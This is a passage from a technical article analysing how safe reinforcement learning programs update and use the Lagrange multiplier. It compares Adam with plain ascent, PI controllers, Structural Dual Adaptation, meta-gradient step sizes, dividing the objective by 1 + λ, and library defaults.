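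Suppose an agent's cost is 300 per episode for the first 20 batches and 35 after that, so its gap above the limit falls from 275 to 10. Adam raises λ to 0.7 in the first 20 batches, where plain ascent at the same η would raise it to about 190, so Adam helps protect against windup. But in batch 200, with the agent still 10 over the limit, √v̂ is about 84 and λ rises by only 0.004 per batch. At that rate, λ would take more than 200 batches to rise by another 1.

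With the opposite history, Adam is a little more responsive than the first-step calculation suggests. If the gap is negligible for 400 batches and then becomes and stays large, the steps grow to about 3.8 times η after a dozen batches, or 0.13 per batch in the example. Adam therefore responds to the size of a violation only relative to earlier violations.

The average m has a shorter memory of about ten updates, but that is still 200,000 environment steps. Suppose the gap is 35 for 50 batches, which takes λ to 1.75, and the cost then drops to 20. The new gap is −5, but m stays positive for 19 more batches, so λ rises by about another 0.23 although the agent is already within its limit. Plain ascent would lower λ in the first compliant batch.

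Clipping at zero creates a similar delay when λ needs to rise, because the clip changes λ but not m. If an agent incurs no cost for a long stretch, λ sits at zero while m settles at −25. If the cost then rises to 30, m stays below zero for 17 batches and λ doesn't move until the eighteenth, whereas plain ascent with a clip would raise it in the first. The delay is short when the violation is larger. If the cost jumps from 20 to 60, λ starts to rise one batch late.

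Setting Adam's first decay rate to zero avoids both delays by removing m, and it keeps the division by √v̂. Another option is to reset m whenever the clip takes effect. Neither option seems to have a published test on a safety multiplier.

### Momentum as a proportional term with the wrong sign

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, give a theoretical reason to distrust momentum here. They study ordinary momentum, without Adam's division, in which λ moves by φ at each update and φ_new = 0.9 φ + α × gap. Every gap eventually adds 10α times its size to λ, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... is 10, but it does so over many updates. At any moment λ is therefore the full running total minus the part that recent gaps have yet to deliver:

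λ = λ0 + 10α × (sum of all gaps) − 90α × (recent average gap).

The first part is integral control, and the last part is a proportional term with a negative gain. The negative term reduces the friction in the spring equation, whereas the positive term used by Stooke and colleagues increases it.

In the same equation, when a violation shrinks from one batch to the next, the recent average is still large but falling, so less is subtracted and λ rises faster than under plain ascent. When a violation is getting worse, λ rises more slowly. Sohrabi and colleagues suspect that this reversed timing causes the overshoot they see. In their analysis of a problem with one parameter and one constraint, every divergent setting has a negative proportional gain, though small negative gains still converge.

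Adam's m fits the same formula as long as √v̂ changes slowly. Its integral gain is η / √v̂ and its proportional gain is −9η / √v̂. In the earlier toy calculation, plain ascent was stable up to η = 0.78, but if λ follows the ten-update average instead of the latest gap, the swings grow once η exceeds about 0.0017.

With Adam at a step size of 0.035, the effective step size is 0.035 / √v̂, which is below 0.0017 only while the typical gap is above about 20. Smaller gaps make the effective step larger, so by this rough estimate the swings shrink until the typical gap is about 20 and then persist. The coefficients are invented, and because v̂ is a slow average, a run of 500 updates may never settle into that state.

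The experiments are less one-sided than the theory, and none of them involves reinforcement learning. In one, Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate two species of iris with the widest possible margin, a problem with 70 constraints and a unique set of correct multipliers. Even after they searched for the best settings of each method, only their controller, which has a positive proportional term, reached the correct multipliers. Plain ascent, momentum and Adam all failed to settle on them, though every method that didn't diverge still classified the flowers perfectly.

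A second experiment is closer to a problem with a cost limit. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a cap on the share of network weights in use. Using more weights helps accuracy, so the best solution is exactly at the cap, as the best policy in a CMDP is usually at the cost limit. The table shows the final share of weights relative to the cap, in percentage points, for each Adam step size they tried on the multiplier.

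| Adam step size | Cap of 50%: distance from cap | Test accuracy | Cap of 30%: distance from cap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +2.02 | 88.17 | +21.66 | 88.46 |
| 0.00008 | −7.30 | 88.62 | −6.94 | 87.65 |
| 0.0008 | −0.99 | 87.68 | −2.61 | 87.36 |
| 0.008 | +0.04 | 86.65 | −0.88 | 86.31 |
| 0.08 | −0.02 | 77.04 | −5.45 | 81.41 |

The smallest step size leaves the constraint violated, and the largest ruins the accuracy. In between, the distance from the cap does not change steadily with the step size, which the paper considers a drawback of Adam because it makes tuning harder. The table does not report the spread across seeds, so some of the unevenness could be noise.

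Yet Adam did much better than plain ascent at their shared step size of 0.0008. Adam ended 1.0 points below the 50% cap and 2.6 below the 30% cap, while plain ascent ended 17.0 and 13.9 points below. Both methods overshot early on, but Adam's multiplier came down quickly once the network met the cap. This is probably because the gap is measured as a fraction, between −0.5 and 0.7. An overshoot of 0.14 therefore lowers a plain multiplier by about 0.0001 per update, while Adam can lower it by as much as 0.0008.

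Ordinary momentum made little difference in this task unless it was strong. With the 30% cap, training ended 13 to 15 points below the cap for all decay rates between −0.9 and 0.7, and 17 points below for a rate of 0.9, the same as Adam's.

Safe reinforcement learning has far fewer multiplier updates than the image task. If the multiplier moved at every minibatch, the image task had about 78,000 updates, so a ten-update memory is negligible there, but it is 2% of a 500-update run. The delays from m and v̂ should therefore be much worse in PPO-Lagrangian than these results suggest, while the benefit of a multiplier that comes down faster may carry over. No published study seems to compare Adam with plain ascent on the multiplier of a safe reinforcement learning agent with everything else equal.

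### Which optimizer the programs run

The OmniSafe guide gives the clipped plain-ascent formula but also lists the multiplier's optimizer as a setting. The library's reference page, OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier*, is similarly inconsistent. It documents the update as λ + η × (cost − limit), which holds only if the optimizer is plain gradient descent, yet the multiplier class takes an optimizer and a learning rate as arguments. The library's configuration files appear to select Adam for PPO-Lagrangian, with a learning rate of 0.035 and a starting multiplier of 0.001, though defaults can change between releases.

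OmniSafe's printed formula for the three-term controller is also unreliable. It multiplies the controller's output by a learning rate and adds the result to the previous λ. That would accumulate the gap twice, since the output already contains a running total of it. The class also has no learning-rate argument. Stooke and colleagues set λ equal to the output.

Published logs give some indirect evidence about which update rule people used. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reran PPO-Lagrangian with multiplier logging on OmniSafe's velocity tasks, where simulated robots run under a speed-related cost limit of 25. On the Ant robot, the cost exceeded the limit by 3.25 on average, counting updates within the limit as zero. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.035 would have moved λ by an average of at least 0.035 × 3.25 = 0.114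 per update from the violations alone, but the logged average change was 0.0075. On Walker2d, the same calculation gives at least 0.171, and the logged average was 0.0115.

Both logged figures are about 15 times too small for plain ascent at 0.035. They fit Adam at that rate, because its steps fall well below η once the gaps are small compared with earlier ones. They would also fit plain ascent at about 0.002 or less, but Yu and colleagues don't give the baseline's rate. If the run used the library's usual rate of 0.035, it did not use the formula in the documentation.

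Comparing step sizes across papers requires knowing the optimizer, since the same 0.035 can be used with plain gradient steps or with Adam. Logging λ before and after the first update is a quick way to check. If λ changed by exactly η, whatever the cost was, the optimizer is almost certainly Adam.

### Solving for the multiplier at every update

Yu and colleagues drop the step size. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation, computes λ from scratch after each batch by minimizing a function of one variable.

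With the policy fixed, the plain Lagrangian is linear in λ, so solving for λ exactly would make it jump between zero and a cap λ_max whenever the cost crossed the limit. Gradient steps avoid these jumps only because they are small.

Their method adds two curved terms. For episodes with returns R_i and costs C_i, and an average cost ĉ, it minimizes

τ log( average of exp((R_i − λC_i)/τ) ) + λ(d − ĉ) + λ²/(2β)

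over λ between 0 and λ_max. Here τ and β are positive settings. Taking the derivative and setting it to zero gives

λ = β (ĉ + m(λ) − d),

clipped to the allowed range. In this formula m(λ) is a weighted average of the episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return R_i − λC_i. A ternary search finds the solution. It evaluates the function at two points inside the range, discards the third of the range next to the worse point, and repeats. Fifteen rounds on a range from 0 to 10 leave an interval about 0.02 wide. The extra computing time was about 1.5%.

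Because λ carries nothing over from earlier batches, the method has no catch-up time or windup, and the starting value affects only the first batch. If every episode in the running example has a cost of 60, the formula with the paper's β of 0.1 gives λ = 0.1 × (60 + 60 − 25) = 9.5 after one batch.

The lack of memory also has a price. For equal episode costs c, the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). The penalty begins when the cost passes half the limit. Yu and colleagues present this early penalty as an advantage, since it acts before a violation. But the cost then settles where the formula yields the multiplier that the policy needs at that cost:

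c = d/2 + λ/(2β).

This matches the limit only if β equals λ/d. A larger β leaves the agent below its limit, and a smaller one leaves it above. The paper's optimality result requires the same kind of match between β and the unknown λ*. Plain ascent removes this kind of error over time because it accumulates the gap. β is in effect a proportional gain with the same units as the step size it replaces, so if the rewards are scaled up tenfold, β must be too.

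The paper's sweep on the Ant task supports this reading. The limit is 25. The second column comes from the formula above with λ = 1.45, inferred from the cost at β = 0.1.

| β | Cost from the formula | Measured cost | Return | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.7 (fitted) | 19.73 | 3,200 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 12.44 | 3,132 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 15.31 | 3,089 | 0.50 |
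| 2 | 12.9 | 10.49 | 3,095 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 11.65 | 3,108 | 0.76 |
| no λ² term | 12.5 | 12.33 | 3,086 | 0.80 |

With a large β, the agent trains against roughly half its cost limit. On Ant this lowers the return by only about 3%. The loss would probably be larger in a task like the circling one, where return drops steeply at low costs. The match also suggests that the program measures costs per episode without discounting, although the pseudocode discounts them. With a discount factor of 0.99, λ would stay at zero until an evenly spread episode cost reached about 125.

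τ probably matters less than one would expect from the formula. At τ = 1, an episode whose penalized return is 5 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. Ant episodes return around 3,200, so m(λ) may be roughly the cost of the episode with the highest penalized return. Setting τ to 1, 1.5 and 2 gave costs between 19.7 and 20.3.

The new method still exceeded the limit much less often during training than PPO-Lagrangian did, in 6.7% of updates versus 38.7% on Ant and 13.0% versus 41.7% on Walker2d. Its multiplier changed about ten times more per update than PPO-Lagrangian's. Part of the improvement comes from aiming for a lower cost. To separate this from the effect of including the average cost ĉ, Yu and colleagues tested a variant that uses m(λ) alone with a fixed threshold of half the limit. This variant exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant, with a final cost of 25.5.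 This is decent evidence that including ĉ helps, perhaps because an average over all episodes is less noisy than m(λ).

At the end of training, over five seeds, the method had the highest return among the PPO-based methods that met the limit on four of the five velocity tasks. On the fifth, Ant, it had almost the same return as PPO-Lagrangian (3,200 against 3,206). Final costs were between 14 and 20.

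On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees only first-person images, the new method was the only one whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and it beat every other compliant method on reward. That criterion disadvantages methods that aim exactly at the limit. The three-term controller exceeded the limit in nine settings, but never by more than 5%. In the Volcanic Venture task, with a limit of 50, the controller stayed close to the limit, with costs between 49.0 and 50.5 at all three difficulty levels, while the new method's costs were further below it, at 29.5, 28.0 and 44.3.

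The baselines on HASARD were also archived runs, mostly three per setting. Some gaps between the new method and the baselines look too large for a multiplier rule to explain. At the first level of Armament Burden, the new method earned 19.5, while PPO with no constraint earned 9.7. The penalty may have helped exploration, or the new runs may differ from the old ones in other ways.

The method has a convergence proof for policies stored as tables. The proof requires the product of the policy's sensitivity to λ and λ's sensitivity to the policy to be below 1. The paper gives an explicit bound on β that guarantees this, but the bound contains the exponential of (largest return + λ_max × largest cumulative cost) / τ. With rewards and costs of up to 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, τ = 1 and λ_max = 10, that exponent is 1,100, and β would have to be smaller than 10^−477. The condition is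 sufficient but not necessary, so training at β = 0.1 may still be stable, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Structural Dual Adaptation thus replaces η with τ, β and λ_max. In its favour, the same values (τ = 1, β = 0.1 and λ_max = 10) worked across all the PPO tasks in the paper, with limits from 5 to 50. λ came near its cap in only one of the five velocity tasks, where it did so in 2.4% of updates.

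### Learning the step size during training

A program can also keep the step size and tune it with gradients while the agent trains. Dan Calian and co-workers proposed this in 2020, in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*. D4PG is an off-policy algorithm for continuous control. The idea is to take one ordinary update and ask how its outcome would have changed with a slightly different η. In a simplified form, the update is

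λ' = λ + η g

x' = x + α (∇J_R − λ' ∇J_C),

where x stands for the policy's parameters and α for their learning rate. If F(x') scores the updated policy, the chain rule gives

dF/dη = −α g (∇J_C · ∇F).

If the agent is over its limit and lowering cost would improve F, this derivative is positive and η rises. If F counts only reward, and reward grows with cost, η falls when the agent is violating the limit. So the choice of F determines whether the method makes training safer, and choosing F is harder than choosing a learning rate. The method also needs a learning rate and a starting value for η.

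Calian and co-workers reported better results than their baselines on four simulated robot domains. They aimed for a good trade-off in settings where a violation is undesirable but tolerable, including cases where the designer has set a limit that the agent can't meet while solving the task. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that a learned η would hold a cost at 25.

*Meta SAC-Lag*, published by Homayoun Honari and co-workers in 2024, applies meta-gradients to a soft actor-critic agent with a multiplier. It adjusts the safety-related settings during training, chiefly the threshold that defines a violation. This goes further than tuning η because it can change how strict the constraint is. The method matched or beat Lagrangian baselines in five simulated environments, and a real robot arm trained with it learned to pour coffee without spilling. It suits a designer who has no particular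 limit in mind. If the problem sets a fixed cost limit of 25, a method that changes the threshold solves a different problem.

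## Dividing the objective by one plus the multiplier

The step size, starting value and parameterization of λ determine its value after each update. The fourth choice is how the program uses that value to train the policy. Many programs, including OmniSafe, divide the penalized objective by 1 + λ, while others leave it undivided. Depending on the rest of the program, the division can change training considerably or have no effect.

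### A weighted average of reward and cost

For a given λ, the policy maximizes J_R − λ J_C. Dividing by 1 + λ and splitting the fraction gives

(J_R − λ J_C) / (1 + λ) = (1 − u) J_R − u J_C, where u = λ / (1 + λ).

The cost weight u is 0 when λ is 0 and approaches 1 as λ grows. The two weights add up to 1, so the policy trains on a weighted average of return and negative cost.

At any fixed λ, 1 + λ is a positive constant, so dividing by it cannot change which policy is best. Suppose λ = 2, and one policy has a return of 20 and a cost of 5, while another has a return of 28 and a cost of 12. Their penalized scores are 10 and 4, or 3.33 and 1.33 after the division, so the first policy scores higher in both cases. The optimal multiplier λ* also stays the same, because the policy gradient is zero at the same point and the multiplier update still uses the undivided constraint gap.

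The size of the policy update changes. The table assumes that the reward and cost gradients each have length 1 and are perpendicular.

| λ | Reward weight 1 − u | Cost weight u | Change in u per unit of λ | Gradient length, undivided | Gradient length, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 4.1 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.91 |
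| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0.99 |

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the combined gradient no longer than the longer of the reward and cost gradients. Without the division, the gradient grows roughly in proportion to λ.

The program has to treat λ as a constant in this objective. If the library also differentiates the single loss (J_R − λ (J_C − d)) / (1 + λ) with respect to λ, the denominator adds a term to the gradient. The multiplier then moves in proportion to J_C − d + J_R and settles only when the cost equals d − J_R. An agent with a return of 15 and a limit of 25 would end up with a cost of 10, and the logged multiplier would seem to work despite being far too strict.

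### The case for dividing

Stooke and colleagues introduced the division to keep the policy's step size consistent. With plain gradient steps at a learning rate α, the policy's parameters move by α (∇J_R − λ ∇J_C), so with a rate that works at λ = 1, the cost term becomes nine times as large at λ = 9. They warned that such large parameter changes destabilize learning. The danger is greater in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because a policy damaged by one bad step also collects the next batch of data.

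PPO's clipping only partly protects against a large λ. It removes the gradient for an action once the policy has shifted that action's probability beyond a set ratio, but at the first gradient step on a new batch every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect.

Achiam, a co-author of the Stooke paper, gave the same reason in his thesis. He added that the factor doesn't change the optimal point and is considered to help numerical stability in practice, but he didn't test the effect on stability. It can't be determined from the paper's experiments either, because Stooke and colleagues used the division in every run, including the traditional Lagrangian baselines.

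They also divided because their reward and cost critics shared parameters with the policy, so all three losses changed the same layers. Suppose the critics contribute a gradient of length 1. In the right-angle example at λ = 9, the undivided policy gradient is nine times as long, so the shared layers would change mostly to reduce cost, and the critics' predictions would get worse. With the division, the policy and critic gradients have about the same length at every λ.

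### Slower recovery from an overshoot

The derivative of u with respect to λ is 1 / (1 + λ)². Lowering λ from 2 to 1 raises the reward weight from 0.33 to 0.5, while lowering it from 9 to 8 raises the weight only from 0.1 to 0.11. A multiplier that has overshot therefore has to fall a long way before reward regains much influence.

In the earlier windup example, λ reached 12.25 and then fell by 0.175 per batch. If λ* is 1, λ takes 64 batches to reach it. Over the first 32 batches, the reward weight rises only from 0.075 to 0.13. It rises to 0.5 over the second 32, with most of that increase in the last 15.

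This would be an obstacle even without the division. At λ = 12.25 the cost gradient counts 12.25 times as much as the reward gradient in either version, so the update points in the same overcautious direction. The division also shortens the step, which matters most for an agent that has learned to stand still. Neither standing still nor small changes to that behaviour incur any cost, so the cost gradient is close to zero. At λ = 9, a plain gradient step would then follow the reward gradient at full strength without the division and at a tenth of that strength with it.

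The slower policy also affects the oscillations between cost and multiplier. Close to the balance point, the division multiplies the policy's speed by s = 1 / (1 + λ*) and leaves the multiplier's speed alone. The one-parameter spring equation becomes

d²x/dt² + s a dx/dt + s η b² x = 0,

which oscillates whenever η b² is greater than s a²/4. The largest η that avoids swings is therefore 1 + λ* times smaller than without the division. With the λ* of 4.33 that Spoor and colleagues measured in the button task, it is more than five times smaller. The convergence proofs want a policy that is fast compared with the multiplier, and the division moves the ratio the other way.

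The toy loop from the discussion of step sizes illustrates the effect. It has λ* = 1 and invented coefficients, and here η is 0.035. In the right-hand column, each batch's change in the gap is divided by 1 + λ.

| First swing, starting at the limit with λ = 0 | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost above the limit | 11 | 10 |
| Batches above the limit | 7 | 10 |
| Sum of the gaps over those batches | 53 | 67 |
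| Highest λ | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Batches below the limit afterwards | 7 | 11 |

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ makes slow swings somewhat worse. The peak cost hardly changes, but the violation lasts longer, λ overshoots further, and the agent stays needlessly cautious for longer. The division also makes the fastest instability less likely, because it roughly doubles the step size at which λ starts to flip up and down with every batch, from 0.78 to about 1.6.

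Stooke and colleagues also pointed out that a controller could set u directly, between 0 and 1, instead of setting λ. Moving u from 0.9 to 0.8 would then be as easy as moving it from 0.2 to 0.1. They thought this might perform better in some cases and left it to future work. One difficulty is that small changes in u near 1 correspond to large changes in λ. For example, raising u from 0.9 to 0.99 raises λ from 9 to 99. If a limit were impossible to meet, u would reach 1 and reward learning would stop.

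### Standardization, trust regions and Adam

All of these effects depend on the policy taking plain gradient steps on the objective as written. Most programs rescale some quantity between computing the objective and updating the weights, which can undo the division.

Standardizing the combined advantages exactly cancels the effect of dividing by 1 + λ. Many PPO programs standardize by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if three actions have reward advantages of 2, 4 and 6 and cost advantages of 3, 1 and −1, then at λ = 9 the combined advantages are −25, −5 and 15, or −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5 after division by 10. Both sets standardize to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the policy update is identical.

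The effect of dividing by 1 + λ depends on when the advantages are standardized. OmniSafe has separate switches for standardizing the reward and cost advantages, and both act before the program combines the two, so dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ afterwards has its full effect. A program that standardizes only once, after combining, can drop the division without changing anything except possible rounding errors.

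TRPO cancels the division too. It computes a search direction from the gradient g and a matrix F that measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities, and then scales the step to use up a fixed allowance δ of change in the policy:

step = √(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) × F⁻¹g.

If g shrinks tenfold, F⁻¹g also shrinks tenfold and the square root grows tenfold, so a TRPO-Lagrangian agent takes the same step with or without the division. A large λ can't lengthen the step.

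Adam is more common. As with the multiplier, its rescaling removes any constant factor from the steps. But 1 + λ changes during training, and Adam takes time to adjust because its average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 policy updates.

Suppose λ jumps from 0 to 9 and the program does not divide the objective by 1 + λ, so the policy gradient becomes about ten times longer. If its direction stays the same, Adam's steps grow to about five times their normal size within 20 updates. They are still three times normal after 100 updates and about a quarter above normal after 1,000. Dividing would have kept the gradient's length nearly constant, so even under Adam it limits the policy's step just after λ jumps.

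The reverse happens when λ falls. If the undivided gradient is ten times its normal length for several thousand updates and then returns to normal, Adam's steps shrink to about a tenth of their usual size and take about 3,500 updates to recover to half. That is 9 batches at the 390 policy steps per batch in Spoor and colleagues' settings. At Stooke and colleagues' 8 steps per batch, it would be over 400, although λ would also have to stay high for hundreds of batches for Adam's average of squared gradients to build up.

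Dividing the objective by one plus the multiplier slows the recovery of return under plain gradient steps but speeds it up under Adam. The estimates ignore gradient noise and come from Adam's formula alone, not from experiments on a safe agent, but the direction of the effect should be reliable.

Limiting the length of the gradient, another setting in OmniSafe's guide, can also have much the same effect as the division. In the right-angle example at λ = 9, a maximum length of 1 shortens the undivided gradient from 9.1 to 1 and leaves the divided one at 0.91, so the two updates are nearly the same. With a maximum of 40, neither gradient is shortened and the difference remains.

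### Terms that sit outside the division

The division changes the weight of the penalized objective relative to any terms added afterwards, even when Adam or gradient clipping cancels most of its effect on the size of the update.

The usual addition to the objective is an entropy bonus, a small reward for random actions that keeps the agent exploring. If its coefficient is 0.01 and the program divides the advantages before adding the bonus, the policy at λ = 9 maximizes 0.1 J_R − 0.9 J_C + 0.01 H, where H is the entropy. The bonus is now ten times stronger relative to reward. Adam rescales the sum of the terms, so it can't correct their relative weights. The best policy at a fixed λ therefore shifts towards more random actions, and the shift grows with λ. This could help an agent that has stopped moving under a heavy penalty to start again, but it could also make a careful agent clumsier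 near hazards. Dividing the bonus along with everything else avoids both effects.

A penalty on the change in the policy behaves like the entropy bonus. Some versions of PPO subtract a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. If this penalty is outside the division, a high λ makes it relatively stronger, so the policy changes less.

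With early stopping, the program measures the KL divergence as it goes through the batch and skips the remaining gradient steps once the divergence passes a target. According to Achiam, the PPO agents in the Safety Gym benchmark relied on this instead of the other regularizers that PPO programs often include. With plain gradient steps, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. If the divided objective at λ = 9 reaches the target after 40 steps, the undivided one reaches it after 4. The policy moves about as far in both cases, but the undivided version bases the whole move on only 4 noisy minibatches. Early stopping therefore prevents most runaway updates but doesn't reduce the noise in the updates.

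Dividing also helps methods with a single critic, because the critic's target changes with λ. The state in the earlier example has an expected future reward of 10 and an expected future cost of 20, so its penalized value drops from −10 to −170 if λ rises from 1 to 9. If the program divides each step's penalized reward r − λc by 1 + λ, the value drops only from −5 to −17.

Safety Starter Agents, the code released with OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, and OmniSafe appear to divide at different points. Safety Starter Agents seems to divide the full policy objective, including the entropy bonus. It also seems to clip only the reward part, so the cost part keeps changing the policy after PPO's clipping has stopped the reward part from doing so. OmniSafe divides the combined advantage, applies PPO's clipping, and then appears to add the entropy bonus at full strength. At λ = 9, the same entropy coefficient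 would have ten times the weight in OmniSafe that it has in Safety Starter Agents. This difference disappears if the coefficient is zero, which appears to be OmniSafe's default for PPO-Lagrangian.

OmniSafe's guide gives the policy objective as J_R − λ J_C, without the division, so anyone who re-implements the method from the guide gets a different algorithm. The guide lists separate updates for the policy, the reward critic and the cost critic, so the problem caused by shared layers in Stooke and colleagues' network shouldn't arise there.

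### Setting the policy's learning rate from the multiplier

With plain gradient steps, dividing the objective by 1 + λ is the same as dividing the policy's learning rate by 1 + λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine whether 1 + λ is the right divisor.

In a small initial experiment on CarRun, a task with a running car, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 did better than 0.0003 when the multiplier λ was fixed at 1, but worse when λ was fixed at 5. So a learning rate tuned at one value of λ can be wrong once λ changes.

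Their analysis starts from a bound on how close the multiplier gets to λ*. They measure this by the dual function D(λ), the value of the Lagrangian when the policy is the best one for that λ. For one constraint and K updates, and with the sign convention that makes larger D better, the shortfall of the best multiplier visited is at most

(λ0 − λ*)² / (2ηK) + η G² / 2 + average policy error.

G is the largest possible constraint gap. The first term comes from a bad starting value for the multiplier and shrinks during training. The second grows with the multiplier's step size η. With costs up to 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 10, G is 110 and the second term is about 6,000η. The third term measures how far each policy update falls short of the best policy for the current λ, and adjusting the policy's learning rate α can reduce it.

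To bound that error, Chen and colleagues make two assumptions about the Lagrangian as a function of the policy's parameters. Its gradient must not change faster than some constant L(λ) = L_R + λ L_C, where L_R and L_C limit the curvature of the reward and cost objectives. It must also be strongly convex when written as a loss to minimize, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least an amount μ, like a bowl. Let δ be the squared distance from the current parameters to the best ones for the current λ. One line of argument bounds the squared distance after the update by

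(2/μ) × (L δ + (L α² − α) × squared gradient length),

which is smallest at α = 1 / (2L). Another bounds it by

(1 − α μ + α² L²) δ,

which is smallest at α = μ / (2L²). Since L rises linearly with λ, the first learning rate falls in inverse proportion to λ for large λ, and the second in inverse proportion to λ².

The second bound guarantees progress because the factor in front of δ is below 1 at the best α. The first bound is at least 1.5 δ even at its best α, since L is at least as large as μ, so it doesn't rule out the policy ending up further from its target than it started. The linear rule is still sound, because a standard result for gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex functions guarantees progress at that step size. The larger problem is that neural-network policies don't give strongly convex objectives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that local convexity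 near a minimum may be enough.

Nobody can readily compute L_R, L_C and μ for a deep network, so they replaced them with adjustable constants:

linear rule: α = H1 / (λ + H2), with H1 = 0.001 and H2 = 3

quadratic rule: α = H1′ / (λ + H2′)², with H1′ = 0.015 and H2′ = 6

In the linear rule, H2 stands for L_R / L_C, so dividing by 1 + λ is the special case H2 = 1, where the reward and the cost have equal curvature. With H2 = 3, the rate falls more slowly as λ grows. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 5 halves it, as in the CarRun experiment, whereas dividing by 1 + λ would cut it by two thirds.

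Their training loss already contained the division, so their learning rates scaled the divided gradient. With plain gradient steps, the linear rule would shrink the policy's step almost as fast as 1/λ², more than their theory recommends. The FSRL library they used appears to train the policy with Adam, which would cancel most of the division and leave the learning rate as the main control. That would also explain why the best rate in CarRun still depended on λ even though the loss was normalized. The cost term in the printed loss doesn't contain the current policy's action probabilities, so its gradient would be zero. This is presumably an error in the paper, not in the code.

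They compared both rules with constant learning rates of 0.0001, 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001, in four tasks where a ball or a car has to run or circle. They used a cost limit of 10 and five seeds per setting, and the three-term controller set λ in every run. With PPO-Lagrangian, the adaptive rules beat every constant rate in the two circling tasks and roughly matched the best one in the two running tasks. The smallest constant rate was the worst in all four tasks, and the largest made training fluctuate or lowered the result. Results with DDPG-Lagrangian, an off-policy method, were similar but more sensitive to the learning rate, and no single constant rate worked in all four tasks.

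The CarRun results are the most detailed and cover each method's rate multiplied by eight factors from 0.2 to 4. I give the averages over these factors, the range of mean returns, and the number of settings with a mean cost above 10.

| Learning rate rule | Average return | Lowest and highest mean return | Average cost | Settings above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 421 to 545 | 8.99 | 3 of 8 |
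| Linear | 529 | 502 to 548 | 10.99 | 4 of 8 |
| Quadratic | 531 | 510 to 548 | 9.94 | 3 of 8 |

The adaptive rules' average return was about 3% higher, but about two thirds of that advantage comes from the smallest factor, where the constant rate was only 0.00005 and the agent learned too slowly. Without that setting, the average returns are 527, 533 and 534. The linear rule's average cost was above the limit, so part of its extra return may come from violating the constraint. The results suggest that a rate tied to λ is harder to set far too low, but they don't show that it makes training safer.

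Chen and colleagues also varied H2 and H2′ by up to 20% in each direction, and mean returns stayed between 531 and 547. This test is narrow because a 20% change in H2 changes the linear rule's rate by less than 20% when λ is 1.

Every run in their comparison divided the loss by 1 + λ, and Stooke and colleagues also did this in every run. Neither set of experiments therefore shows how a PPO-Lagrangian agent would have trained without the division.

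## Setting the four choices together

Most programmers probably inherit all four choices from the defaults of a public library. Comparing those defaults requires seven settings for each program: the starting value of λ, the step size, the optimizer, how the program stores λ, any cap on λ, how often the program updates λ, and whether it divides the objective by 1 + λ.

### The settings that people copy

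The table adds two programs to those already discussed in detail. FSRL is an open-source library that sets λ with the three-term controller by default. The settings for Safe RLHF, the method for language models, come from a copy of a launch script by its developer, PKU-Alignment. A question mark means the value is likely but should be checked in the release being used.

| Program or paper | Start | Step size | Optimizer | Storage | Cap | λ changes | Divides by 1 + λ |
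|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Starter Agents | 1 ? | 0.05 ? | Adam ? | Softplus | None ? | Once per batch ? | Yes ? |
| OmniSafe | 0.001 ? | 0.035 ? | Adam ? | Clipped | None unless set | Once per batch | Yes |
| SafePO | 0.001 | 0.035 | Adam | Clipped ? | None ? | Once per batch | Yes |
| FSRL | 0 | Gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 | None (controller) | Clipped | None | Before each policy update | Yes, by default |
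| Safe RLHF | 1 | 0.1 | Plain steps ? | Log-space | 5 | Every training step ? | Yes ? |
| Spoor and colleagues, dual ascent | 1 | 0.035 | Not stated | Clipped | None listed | Every 20,000 steps | Yes |

OmniSafe's row has question marks because its multiplier class has no defaults for the starting value, step size or optimizer. A configuration file sets all three, so two people who report using OmniSafe may have trained with different settings. The class also raises any starting value below 0.00001 to 0.00001, which makes no practical difference to a clipped multiplier.

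The missing optimizer in the last row matters more. Spoor and colleagues give the formula for plain gradient ascent, but they ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, which passes the constraint gap to the optimizer set in the configuration. If they kept the library's apparent default, their "gradient ascent" runs used Adam. Estimates that assume plain ascent with a step size of 0.035 for their runs, including some in earlier sections, would then greatly overstate how fast the multiplier changes.

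FSRL uses separate gains on the current gap and the running total instead of a single step size. The default gain on the current gap (0.05) is 100 times the gain on the running total (0.0005), so λ mostly follows the latest violation. With several costs, FSRL divides the objective by one plus the sum of all the multipliers, so two multipliers of 2 give reward a weight of one fifth.

The column for how often λ changes also doesn't show how much data each update averages over. The Safe RLHF script averages the harmfulness score over a window of 128 episodes, which covers eight batches at 16 prompts per batch on one device. OmniSafe reads the episode cost from its logger, and its guide lists a window length for the logger's averages. If that window covers 100 episodes and applies to cost, as it appears to, each update in the running example averages over five batches. When the agent's cost jumps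 from 20 to 60, the first update then uses an average of 28, so the gap is 3 instead of 35.

### Counting updates until λ reaches 2

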